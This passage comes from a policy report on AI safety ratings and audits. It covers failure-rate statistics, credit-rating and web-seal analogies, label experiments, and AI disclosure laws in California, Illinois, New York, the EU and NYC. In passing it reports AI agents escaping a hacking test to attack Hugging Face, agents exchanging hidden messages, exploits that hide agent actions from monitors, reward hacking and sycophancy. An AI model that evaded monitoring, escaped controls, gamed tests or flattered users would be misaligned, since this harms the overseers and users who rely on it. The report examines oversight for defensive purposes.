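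### Which reforms would help with rare failures

Most of these reforms make readers more likely to learn what the assessor knows, but fewer help the assessor find rare failures.

| Reform | Effect on honesty | Effect on rare failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and pooled payment | Strong | Indirect |
| No company veto, and open dispute over redactions | Strong | None on finding them |
| Unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds evidence | Strong | Helps if the evidence concerns them |
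| Private conversations with any employee | Strong | Strong |
| Access to monitoring records and code | Moderate | Strong |
| Planted faults as a check on assessors | Strong | Strong for similar faults |
| A duty to fix problems and let assessors verify the fix | Moderate | Prevents repeats of known failures |

Monitoring records help because the developer's software has already searched far more uses than an assessor could. Take a system with ten million uses a day, of which ten end in a severe failure. A random sample of 2,000 uses would contain, on average, 0.002 of those failures. Now suppose that the developer's monitor flags 10,000 uses a day for review, including eight of the ten failures. If the assessor draws 2,000 cases from the flagged ones instead, the chance of seeing at least one severe failure is

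$$1-(1-0.2)^8 \approx 0.83.$$

The assessor would still learn nothing about the two failures that the monitor missed. Reading the monitor's code, as METR and Redwood did, helps with those. An exploit that lets an agent hide its actions might lead to harm only once in millions of uses, but the weakness is always in the code, where a skilled reader can find it. The greatest benefit of deep access is probably that an assessor can examine the mechanism meant to prevent a rare failure instead of trying to observe the failure.

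Honesty still determines how much a reader can learn from such work. If the assessor was not allowed to publish a serious flaw in the monitor, a clean public report is weak evidence about the monitor. But neither honesty nor access lowers the upper bound that a clean record supports for the failure rate.

Private conversations with employees help with both problems, because employees may know about a failure before it appears in test results. An assessor who could talk to anyone at OpenAI might have heard about the messages the company's agents were leaving each other in May. Under the terms Apollo accepted in November, an employee outside OpenAI's list who had seen such messages could approach Apollo, but Apollo would have to tell OpenAI before discussing the messages.

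## How a rating can mislead deployers and the public

A hospital manager can draw a false conclusion from a rating even if the assessor has good access, tests carefully and publishes everything. The manager usually sees only a letter, a rank or a seal, and has to guess what the assessor measured.

### Five misreadings

Deployers and the public can mistake a company's grade for a rating of its product. The AI Safety Index gives Google DeepMind one overall score, 2.01, but in Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Such results have little effect on the company's grade. If the Index's reviewers weighed the indicators in each domain evenly, benchmark results would account for only about 7% of the score. eWeek considers the Index more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products, and advises buyers to ask vendors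 for current test results, incident-response procedures and an explanation of any change in their safety commitments.

Readers can also mistake a relative rank for an absolute level of safety. Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, and in the Existential Safety domain a D+ shared first place. Suppose a hospital can tolerate one wrong dose per million notes, and the best of nine models makes one per 10,000. The top-ranked model's error rate is then 100 times what the hospital can tolerate. If all nine developers halved their failure rates, the ranking would stay the same. A low rank can also make a model look worse than it is, since the lowest-ranked model may be adequate for recommending music.

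A third misreading is to take "no failures found" to mean "no failures". After 2,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15%, as calculated earlier, so a hospital that produces a thousand notes a day can't rule out an average of one or two wrong doses a day. This misreading often arises when someone shortens the result. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported no confirmed case of unprompted sabotage by GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests. Someone writing a sales brochure could shorten that to "does not sabotage", which is a much stronger claim.

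Ratings also go out of date. The Summer 2026 Index used evidence up to June 3, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A buyer who read about the grades in eWeek on August 9 saw a score for OpenAI that didn't account for the attack. Milad Pira, an assistant professor interviewed by the television station KERO, suggests repeating audits every six to twelve months. That may be too slow for a leading model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, updated it in ChatGPT in August, and began rolling out its successor in September.

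The last misreading is to assume that a model's rating also holds for a deployer's own configuration. Some employers around Bakersfield use AI to screen job applicants, and Pira warned that a tool tested on people elsewhere may be less accurate or less fair for local residents. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants with foreign diplomas and 1.6% of all others. If 5% of the qualified applicants in the test had foreign diplomas, the tool wrongly rejected about 2% of qualified applicants overall. At an employer where 40% have foreign diplomas, it wrongly rejects about 5%. A deployer can also change the error rate by giving the system different instructions or permissions.

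### Credit ratings before 2008

Investors made similar mistakes on a very large scale before the financial crisis of 2008. A credit rating expresses how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the top grade. Coval, Jurek and Stafford explain in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2008) how banks made AAA securities out of risky loans. A bank pooled many loans and sold claims on the pool, ranked by priority of repayment. The junior claims took the first losses, so the senior claims were safer than the average loan.

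In the simplest example, two bonds each have a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with probability $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1%. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time, so pooling has made it no safer than a single bond.

Real defaults fall between these extremes because a recession affects many borrowers at once. Suppose one year in ten is bad. Each bond has a 55% chance of default in a bad year and 5% in any other year, which still averages 10%. If the defaults are independent within each kind of year, the result is:

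| | Ordinary year | Bad year | Average | Share of failures in bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 5% | 55% | 10% | 55% |
| Senior claim | 0.25% | 30.25% | 3.25% | 93% |

An agency that assumed independence would have rated the senior claim on a 1% failure rate, when the true average was 3.25%. An investor given the correct average would still not know that nearly all the failures come in bad years, when other investments are also losing money. Coval and colleagues point out that a credit rating contains no information about when a default is likely to happen. Two securities with the same grade can therefore carry very different risks.

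Banks made the ratings still more fragile by pooling claims from existing pools. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each and combined the middle-priority claims into a new pool. The middle claim on this new pool received a AAA rating when each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years. If the actual chance was 7.5%, the correct rating was only BBB-, the lowest investment grade. At 10%, the claim lost half its expected value. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA claims it had rated on pools of this general type, which held securities backed by mortgages and other consumer loans.

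The issuers paid for these ratings, and by 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products. American regulators later found an email in which an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But a committee of central banks had concluded in 2005 that the conflict of interest was no worse than for ordinary bonds, because agencies had reputations to protect. Coval and colleagues argue that regulators and investors also failed to see how pooling magnified small errors, and they do not put most of the blame on the agencies' incentives.

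In rating shopping, an issuer asks several agencies for an opinion and publishes the most favourable one. This can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. The same could happen with AI tests. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, an assessor who runs 2,100 tests has a 12% chance of seeing no failure. If a developer hires three such assessors, there is a 32% chance that at least one sees no failure, and the developer could advertise that result alone. To interpret the result, a buyer would need to know how many assessors the developer had hired.

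Safeguards around an AI system work like the senior claim. If an agent attempts something harmful in 10% of tasks and a monitor misses 10% of attempts, harm occurs in 1% of tasks only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to what makes the agent misbehave. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may miss exactly the cases the agent gets wrong. Failures can also cluster in time. In the earlier example of a heavily used system, the 3,650 failures a year could occur ten a day, or nearly all on one afternoon after a faulty update. An insurer that covers hundreds of hospitals using the same model should worry much more about the second case, even though the average failure rate is the same.

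Bond ratings are an imperfect comparison for AI ratings. Default is well defined, and agencies have long records of it. Fitch, for example, put the ten-year default rate at 0.19% for AAA corporate bonds and 10.18% for BB+ bonds. No comparable figures exist for AI grades, so the buyer of a model graded C+ knows less than a bond investor did. But developers have less precise control over a model's test results than banks had over bond ratings, since a bank could adjust the size of a senior claim until it just qualified for AAA. Bank regulation also magnified the damage, because banks had to hold only half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones.

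### Web trust seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy. His data covered about 530,000 popular sites and came from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software registered on websites, downloaded their programs and recorded any spam or unwanted software that followed.

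SiteAdvisor's tests found 50 of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites (5.4%) untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified sites. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail such tests.

A seal should raise a reader's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In these data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had TRUSTe's seal. Someone who saw the seal should therefore have roughly doubled their estimate of the odds that the site was untrustworthy.

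The explanation is self-selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site may gain many visitors. A certifier can counteract this by rejecting bad applicants, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own statements. It also collected up to $7,999 a year from each certified site, and Edelman cites a count of only two revocations in ten years.

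TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding in a blog post about an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before being certified. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are untrustworthy, and the certifier rejects 120 applicants, including half of the untrustworthy ones. Of the 880 sites it certifies, 50 (5.7%) are untrustworthy. The certifier has improved the group, but the certified sites are still worse than the rest of the web if fewer than 5.7% of other sites are untrustworthy.

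A fairer objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices and had no rules against sending a lot of email. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, so he measured what they cared about. On that view, much of the harm came from users misreading the seal, as a buyer would by treating a governance grade as a measure of product safety. Edelman also disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

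BBBOnLine, a seal programme that examined its applicants more closely, did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the data were untrustworthy, though with so few cases the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. The programme had issued only 631 certificates in total and later closed to new applicants.

Self-selection is a danger for AI certificates and commissioned audits, because companies choose whether to apply. It doesn't affect which companies the AI Safety Index covers, since the Future of Life Institute grades them whether or not they cooperate. Voluntary participation also need not attract worse companies. All four of the Index's top companies answered its survey, compared with one of the other five, although answering itself raised their grades. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers also audit applicants, which is a stronger check than relying on the applicants' own statements.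 The TRUSTe comparison probably best fits the many small firms that build products on another company's model and that few outsiders examine.

In theory, a worthless seal should disappear as users learn to ignore it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's survived because some users learned slowly or not at all. Yet a user who gave an email address to one of the certified sites received 485 messages a week, and would almost certainly have noticed. If an AI system fails once in a million uses, most deployers will go years without seeing a failure they could learn from. A misleading certificate for rare failures could therefore last much longer than one for spam.

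### How people respond to AI labels

Several experiments have tested whether labels change people's trust in AI. Far fewer have tested whether people understand what the assessor measured.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people were shown fictional AI systems with or without a "trustworthy AI" label. In the largest, with 846 participants, mostly in Britain, the label raised trust by roughly one point on a seven-point scale. The increase was about the same for high-stakes systems, such as one that screened job applicants, as for low-stakes ones, such as one that recommended music. In an earlier experiment, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one, even though the list included no test results.

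In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) randomly assigned red, yellow or green labels to imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Her 100 participants knew the general criteria, but the colours weren't based on any thresholds. Participants still trusted products more, and would pay more for them, when the label indicated higher trustworthiness. They rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one. Participants who reported knowing more about AI responded more strongly to the colours, so knowledge of AI may not protect people from a poorly founded label.

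It was reasonable for these participants to rely on the labels, since the experimenters told them that the labels reflected published criteria and they had no other evidence. But the products were imaginary, so there was no real safety against which to judge whether the participants' trust was too high or too low.

Other results are mixed. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the organisation that issued them. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) gave responsible authorities and personal experience as the main sources of trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a possible tipping point, below which a label can increase trust and above which it adds nothing. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that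 labels increased trust and could ease worries about privacy, but that worries about how well a model performs, which are the ones relevant to rare failures, were harder to address.

Wischnewski and colleagues come closest to addressing whether people understand ratings. Their participants most wanted seals based on verification of the system, but understood that kind of seal least.

A clear warning may change people's opinions without changing their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery lowered their trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had only a limited effect on how much its advice influenced them.

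None of this shows what failure rate a hospital manager infers from a C+ or a green light. Researchers could show managers the phrase "passed all 2,000 safety tests" and ask how many errors they would expect in a million notes, then repeat the question with a more detailed label and check whether the answers improve.

### What ratings do well

Ratings are still useful even though people can misread them, because even a crude rating can reveal a large difference in how often models fail in common ways. At the rates in Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about twice in 250 runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen more than forty times. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and a company that wants a coding agent should take it seriously.

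Developers sometimes claim less than their tests support. If a model fails on none of AdvBench's 520 prompts, the odds that its failure rate is one in 100 rather than one in 200 fall more than tenfold. Kaur considers that a stronger statement than any in current system cards. The hospital could rely on a result like this to rule out frequent dosing errors, as long as the tests resemble its own notes.

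Ratings can also put pressure on the lowest-rated companies. Pfeuffer's participants would pay more for better-rated products. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a certified system trusted uncertified ones less. If real buyers react the same way, a developer with a poor rating has a commercial reason to improve. Depending on the rating, the developer may make the system safer or only improve what the assessor measures.

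Public grades have not stopped companies from weakening their policies. eWeek reports that the Index's reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development on their own if risks approached certain thresholds. These are the four highest-rated companies, so a company can lead the ranking while its policies get weaker.

### A clean result as an honest label

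Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields for reporting a clean result, including the number of tests, the correlation between them, and how often the same procedure detects a known fault. Developers already have most of this information. The form is too technical for most hospital managers, and it has no expiry date, which Brundage and colleagues consider essential for an audit finding. In the hospital's case, a shorter label could replace the phrase "passed all 2,000 safety tests". The details here are invented.

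| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Discharge-note assistant, model version of November 2, 2026, with the hospital's own instructions and no access to prescriptions |
| Failure counted | A dose in the note that could harm the patient |
| Conditions tested | English notes for adult inpatients, based on past records, with no deliberate attempt to cause errors |
| Tests | 2,000 notes from 80 templates, equivalent to about 1,000 independent tests |
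| Failures observed | None |
| Upper bound, 95% confidence | 0.30%, or three wrong doses in 1,000 notes |
| Not tested | Premature infants and other children; other languages; missing allergies; whether the model recognised the test |
| Claim not supported | Fewer than one wrong dose in a million notes |
| Independence | The developer paid the assessor but could not change this label |
| Expiry | May 2, 2027, or any earlier change to the model, instructions or permissions |

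The upper bound is the one calculated earlier for 80 templates with a correlation of 0.1. About 1,000 independent clean tests would give the same bound, so the label shows that number.

The row for the unsupported claim follows Kaur's suggestion that if an assessor suspects a harm is too rare for any feasible number of clean tests to rule out, the report should say so and name the other evidence the developer relies on. Here, that evidence might be a pharmacist's check of every note, with a measured rate of how often the check misses errors.

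The hospital could shorten the label to three sentences for patients: "This version made no dangerous dosing errors in 2,000 test notes for adults. The tests cannot rule out an error rate of up to three in 1,000. Nobody has tested it on notes for children."

Some readers would probably take the bound as a forecast, expect three wrong doses a day, and reject a model that may be no worse than the hospital's doctors. The label should therefore show the bound alongside the doctors' error rate and a best estimate of the model's.

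A manager can act on this label in ways a seal or letter grade does not allow. A hospital with a neonatal ward, for example, could keep the assistant away from neonatal notes or, before signing the contract, have an assessor run the missing tests.

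## What the law requires assessors and developers to disclose

A hospital can ask for such a label when it negotiates a contract, but none of the rules below requires anyone to supply one. Most of these rules concern compliance audits, which check whether a company did what it promised or what a statute requires. Few call for a safety assessment, which examines how a system behaves and what harm it could do.

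If a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for hacking ability before release, an auditor who finds test records with the right dates can report full compliance. The auditor would reach the same opinion even if the tests were too few to reveal a failure rate of one in 1,000, or if the model identified every one as a test.

A vague framework is also easier to comply with than a precise one, because an auditor can't find that a company exceeded a risk limit it never set. SaferAI's low scores for risk tolerance suggest that few developers set a clear limit.

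| Rule and start date | Who it covers | What someone must examine | Who sees the result | Could it reveal a rare failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | The developer's own view of catastrophic risk | Public for frameworks and summaries, state for incidents | Only after very serious harm, or certain kinds of deception |
| California SB 813, criteria due May 2027 | Auditors who want state designation | Nothing, since audits are voluntary | State, for reports on auditors' methods | No |
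| California AB 1405, compulsory from January 2029 | Anyone who audits compliance with state law on AI | Compliance, if a company commissions an audit | The audited company | Possibly, but only to the company |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large developers of advanced models | Compliance, every year | Public, under the law's publication rules | If it breached a stated commitment |
| New York RAISE Act, January 2027 | Large developers of advanced models | The developer's own view of severe risk | Public for frameworks, state for incidents | Only after a serious incident |
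| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, August 2025 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The model's behaviour and risks | EU regulator, and sometimes a public summary | After one death or serious injury |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | No legal duty | No legal duty | Depends on each company's agreement |
| New York City Local Law 144, enforced from July 2023 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Public | No |

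### California's rules for auditors

SB 813, one of two AI laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, expressly does not require a company to undergo an audit before it develops, deploys or operates an AI system. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* therefore gives the wrong impression of the two laws. The enacted text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

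SB 813 creates a state designation, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. A state agency must set the criteria, taking into account an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the auditor market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. This removes only the most direct incentive to give a good rating, because companies will still choose whom to hire, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

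Each designated organisation must send the state a yearly report on its standards and methods, and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the kind of redaction and keeps the original for five years. These reports could help readers compare assessors, for example by showing which ones check their methods on models with known faults. But the law doesn't require the reports to include any findings about a company or a model.

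According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have had a new commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", the second covering the safety, reliability and robustness of systems in operation. Legislators removed both. The enacted law sets criteria for auditors but does not define what counts as a safe system. It makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm.

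From January 1, 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Most published ratings seem to fall outside that definition. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on its own initiative, and Gray Swan measures how models behave, so neither appears to need registration for that work.

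A registered auditor has to give the audited company a signed report that covers:

- the scope, the results and the evidence behind them
- possible remedies for each deficiency
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, where these are within the scope
- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access

The last item matters most for rare failures, because an auditor who asked for monitoring logs and didn't get them has to record that. But the report goes only to the company, which has no duty under AB 1405 to publish it. A hospital that wants to know about such gaps would have to ask its supplier for the report, and the supplier could refuse. The law also does not require an upper bound on any failure rate.

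The auditor must keep the report and its supporting evidence for at least ten years. If a rare failure first appears three years after the audit, investigators can still check what the auditor tested.

AB 1405's conflict rules stop auditors from evaluating their own work, or from taking on an audit where there are reasonable signs of bias, such as a financial interest in the company. Nobody can work on the audit if they held material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous twelve months. An earlier version also barred auditors from accepting employment with the company for twelve months after the audit, but the enacted version bars this only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and then immediately apply for a job there. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

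Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements. The state must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but a buyer who sees the advertisement may never look there. TRUSTe's seals suggest that some buyers will take the number as a sign of quality anyway.

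Newsom shortened the timetable on September 18 with Executive Order N-9-26. The agency now has until May 1, 2027, to publish the designation criteria, eight months earlier than SB 813 required, and until December 1, 2027, to do the main work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029, according to the law-firm summary on Mondaq.

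### Incident reports under SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved, if at all.

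*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning. Companies know the most about their models, so the report recommends that the state let them design their own practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and have public bodies check their claims. Several of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the disclosures. These jobs give them relevant experience but also a stake in the approach.

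The checking depends heavily on incident reports. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The statute counts four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury
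- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar. The Hugging Face attack might not meet it. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the attack, so it would qualify only if it counted as deception outside a test designed to provoke deception. A lawyer could argue either way, because the agents were in a hacking test, but the test wasn't designed to make them escape.

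Regulators learn little about rare failures if developers have to report only those that cause injuries. If one loss of control in a hundred ends in an injury, it takes 299 losses of control for the chance of at least one reportable injury to reach 95%. Regulators would learn about the problem much sooner if developers also had to report the harmless cases.

The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm that builds up one case at a time. It requires a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a system's dosing errors killed ten patients a day, each in a different hospital, no single death would reach the threshold. Dosing errors would be excluded even if a single event met the threshold, because the definition covers only help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting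 without meaningful oversight, and escape from human control.

The public doesn't see the reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* summary. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymous summary each year from 2027, but there are so few large developers that it may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous. A hospital is therefore unlikely to learn that its own supplier had an incident.

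Large developers must summarise for the state any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Outside tests of released models don't cover unreleased models, one of which did most of the damage in July. The summaries are confidential, though, and cover only the risks a developer has thought to assess.

### What California's expert group proposed

Newsom's order also asked state agencies and outside experts to recommend stronger laws by November 16. He presented the resulting 85-page report in Washington two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The report's recommendations would move California from voluntary compliance audits to compulsory safety assessments.

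Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that, under a California proposal, the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed organisations would turn the standards into tests. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, these organisations would get enough access to run the tests and would give regulators their unredacted findings. Giving regulators the findings would fix the weakest part of AB 1405, under which the audited company may be the only reader of the audit.

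The experts suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them, but did not recommend it outright. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. The Gujarat reform combined assignment with repeat measurements, so California would probably also need a way to check the assigned auditors' work.

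Developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the definition of a critical incident would expand to include loss of control. A shorter deadline helps other companies defend themselves during an attack, but the definition matters more for rare failures. The OpenAI staff who let the test continue after the June 27 alert apparently did not think they had discovered an incident, so a 48-hour deadline would not have helped. A duty to report near misses might have helped if it covered alerts that staff had dismissed.

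Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. This would help people like the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October bring information to the state, but it wouldn't settle what current staff may tell an assessor.

The report also proposes letting California order an immediate shutdown when there is compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, with court review afterwards. That power would do little against a failure nobody has detected, but it would let officials act on an alarming test result. At present, an assessor who finds a serious danger can usually only tell the developer or publish the finding.

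None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and CalMatters quotes governor-elect Xavier Becerra as saying he will move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The experts considered only catastrophic risk, so the full package would not require anyone to test how often a discharge-note assistant writes a wrong dose. According to CalMatters, they argue that other harms will be easier to assess once the state has qualified auditors for catastrophic risk. That seems right about the auditors' independence and access, but the tests would need different expertise.

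### Illinois and New York

Illinois is the first state in this group to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Large developers of advanced models will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The law also sets rules on auditors' access, how long companies keep the results and what they publish, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by Transparency Coalition, which advised on the bill.

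Transparency Coalition compares these auditors to accounting firms and describes their task as verifying that a company follows its safety protocols and the law. The Illinois audit is therefore a compliance audit, mostly of a framework the developer wrote. The developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and a report before it deploys a new or substantially changed model, but both give the developer's own conclusions.

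A compliance audit can still uncover a rare failure if the failure involved a broken commitment. Suppose OpenAI's framework had required staff to pause any test in which agents reach the internet without permission. An auditor who read the June alert could then have reported a clear breach. If OpenAI had written only that it "monitors its tests", the same alert would have been evidence of compliance.

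A yearly audit is frequent enough to check whether a company kept its commitments for every model it trained, because the auditor can review the past year's records. It may be too slow for testing the models themselves.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is closer to SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they don't need an outside audit. Virginia has so far only asked a legislative commission to study licences for auditors, and the study could lead to a bill in early 2027.

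### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a safety assessment. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and reduce any systemic risks they find. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

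The Act lets providers do their own evaluations. The duty to involve outsiders comes from the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show how they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, alongside their own tests. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. If enough evaluators use this access, it could help find failures too rare to show up in a short test before launch.

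The requirement for outside tests before release has two exceptions. One lets a signatory skip them if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With few capable assessors and many new models, this exception could come up often.

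The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. This saves effort on minor updates, but it is hard to justify for rare failures. At failure rates near one in a million, neither model will have any recorded failures, and the new one could fail a hundred times as often without anyone noticing. The provider may rely partly on benchmarks that show the new model is no more capable than the old one. These are reasonable evidence about its ability to help with a weapon, but poor evidence about how reliably it behaves.

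Results go to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. Signatories publish a summary only as far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore know how many tests an evaluator ran even if a customer such as a hospital sees at most a one-paragraph summary.

The EU's threshold for reporting incidents is much lower than California's. A "serious incident" includes one death or one case of serious harm to a person's health, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. Signatories have ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to health. If the model behind the hospital's assistant wrote a dose that killed a patient, the provider would have to report it if it found out. It may well not find out, because the hospital might blame the doctor who signed the note. Even if there were ten such deaths a day, in ten hospitals,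 the provider might not hear about any of them.

### The federal pledge

No U.S. federal statute imposes comparable duties. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, is voluntary.

The pledge has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its November agreements. But it lets a company and its assessor decide what to examine and what to publish. A company that broke the pledge would be embarrassed and might face questions about whether it had misled its customers, but it would not have broken a law on AI audits.

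### How a disclosure law worked in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people must have a bias audit done by an independent auditor within the past year. They must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, by sex, race and ethnicity:

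$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. City rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. A tool that rejected all 15 members of a small group among 1,000 applicants could therefore have a summary that shows no problem. The exception is reasonable because a ratio based on 15 people is unreliable, but it hides the kind of failure that an average misses.

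In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The 95% of employers for which the researchers found no report did not necessarily all break the law. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. If 40 of the 391 employers had tools covered by the law, 18 reports would mean 45% compliance. If all 391 did, compliance would be 4.6%. The researchers called this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. An employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

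The city could have investigated, but it relied mainly on complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

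A law about rare failures would work badly if it relied on the people harmed to report them. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and patients rarely know that they received a wrong dose, so few will complain.

The state laws on advanced AI avoid part of this problem. They cover companies mostly on the basis of computing power and revenue, so the covered companies are few and well known. If a large developer in Illinois posted no audit in 2028, journalists would notice within days. An audit that is posted but too narrow will be harder to notice, and catching it will require someone in the state government to read the reports and be able to judge them.

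### The objection to fragmented standards

Developers may soon have to satisfy California, Illinois, New York and the EU at once. President Trump has objected to a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Fredly, 2026, *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse*). In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, arguing that fragmented rules could make the country less competitive (TIME, *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*). Trump signed an order aimed at "excessive state regulation" that December, but the order does not itself override any state law, according to a law firm's analysis (Weintraub, 2026, *Trump’s AI Executive Order*).

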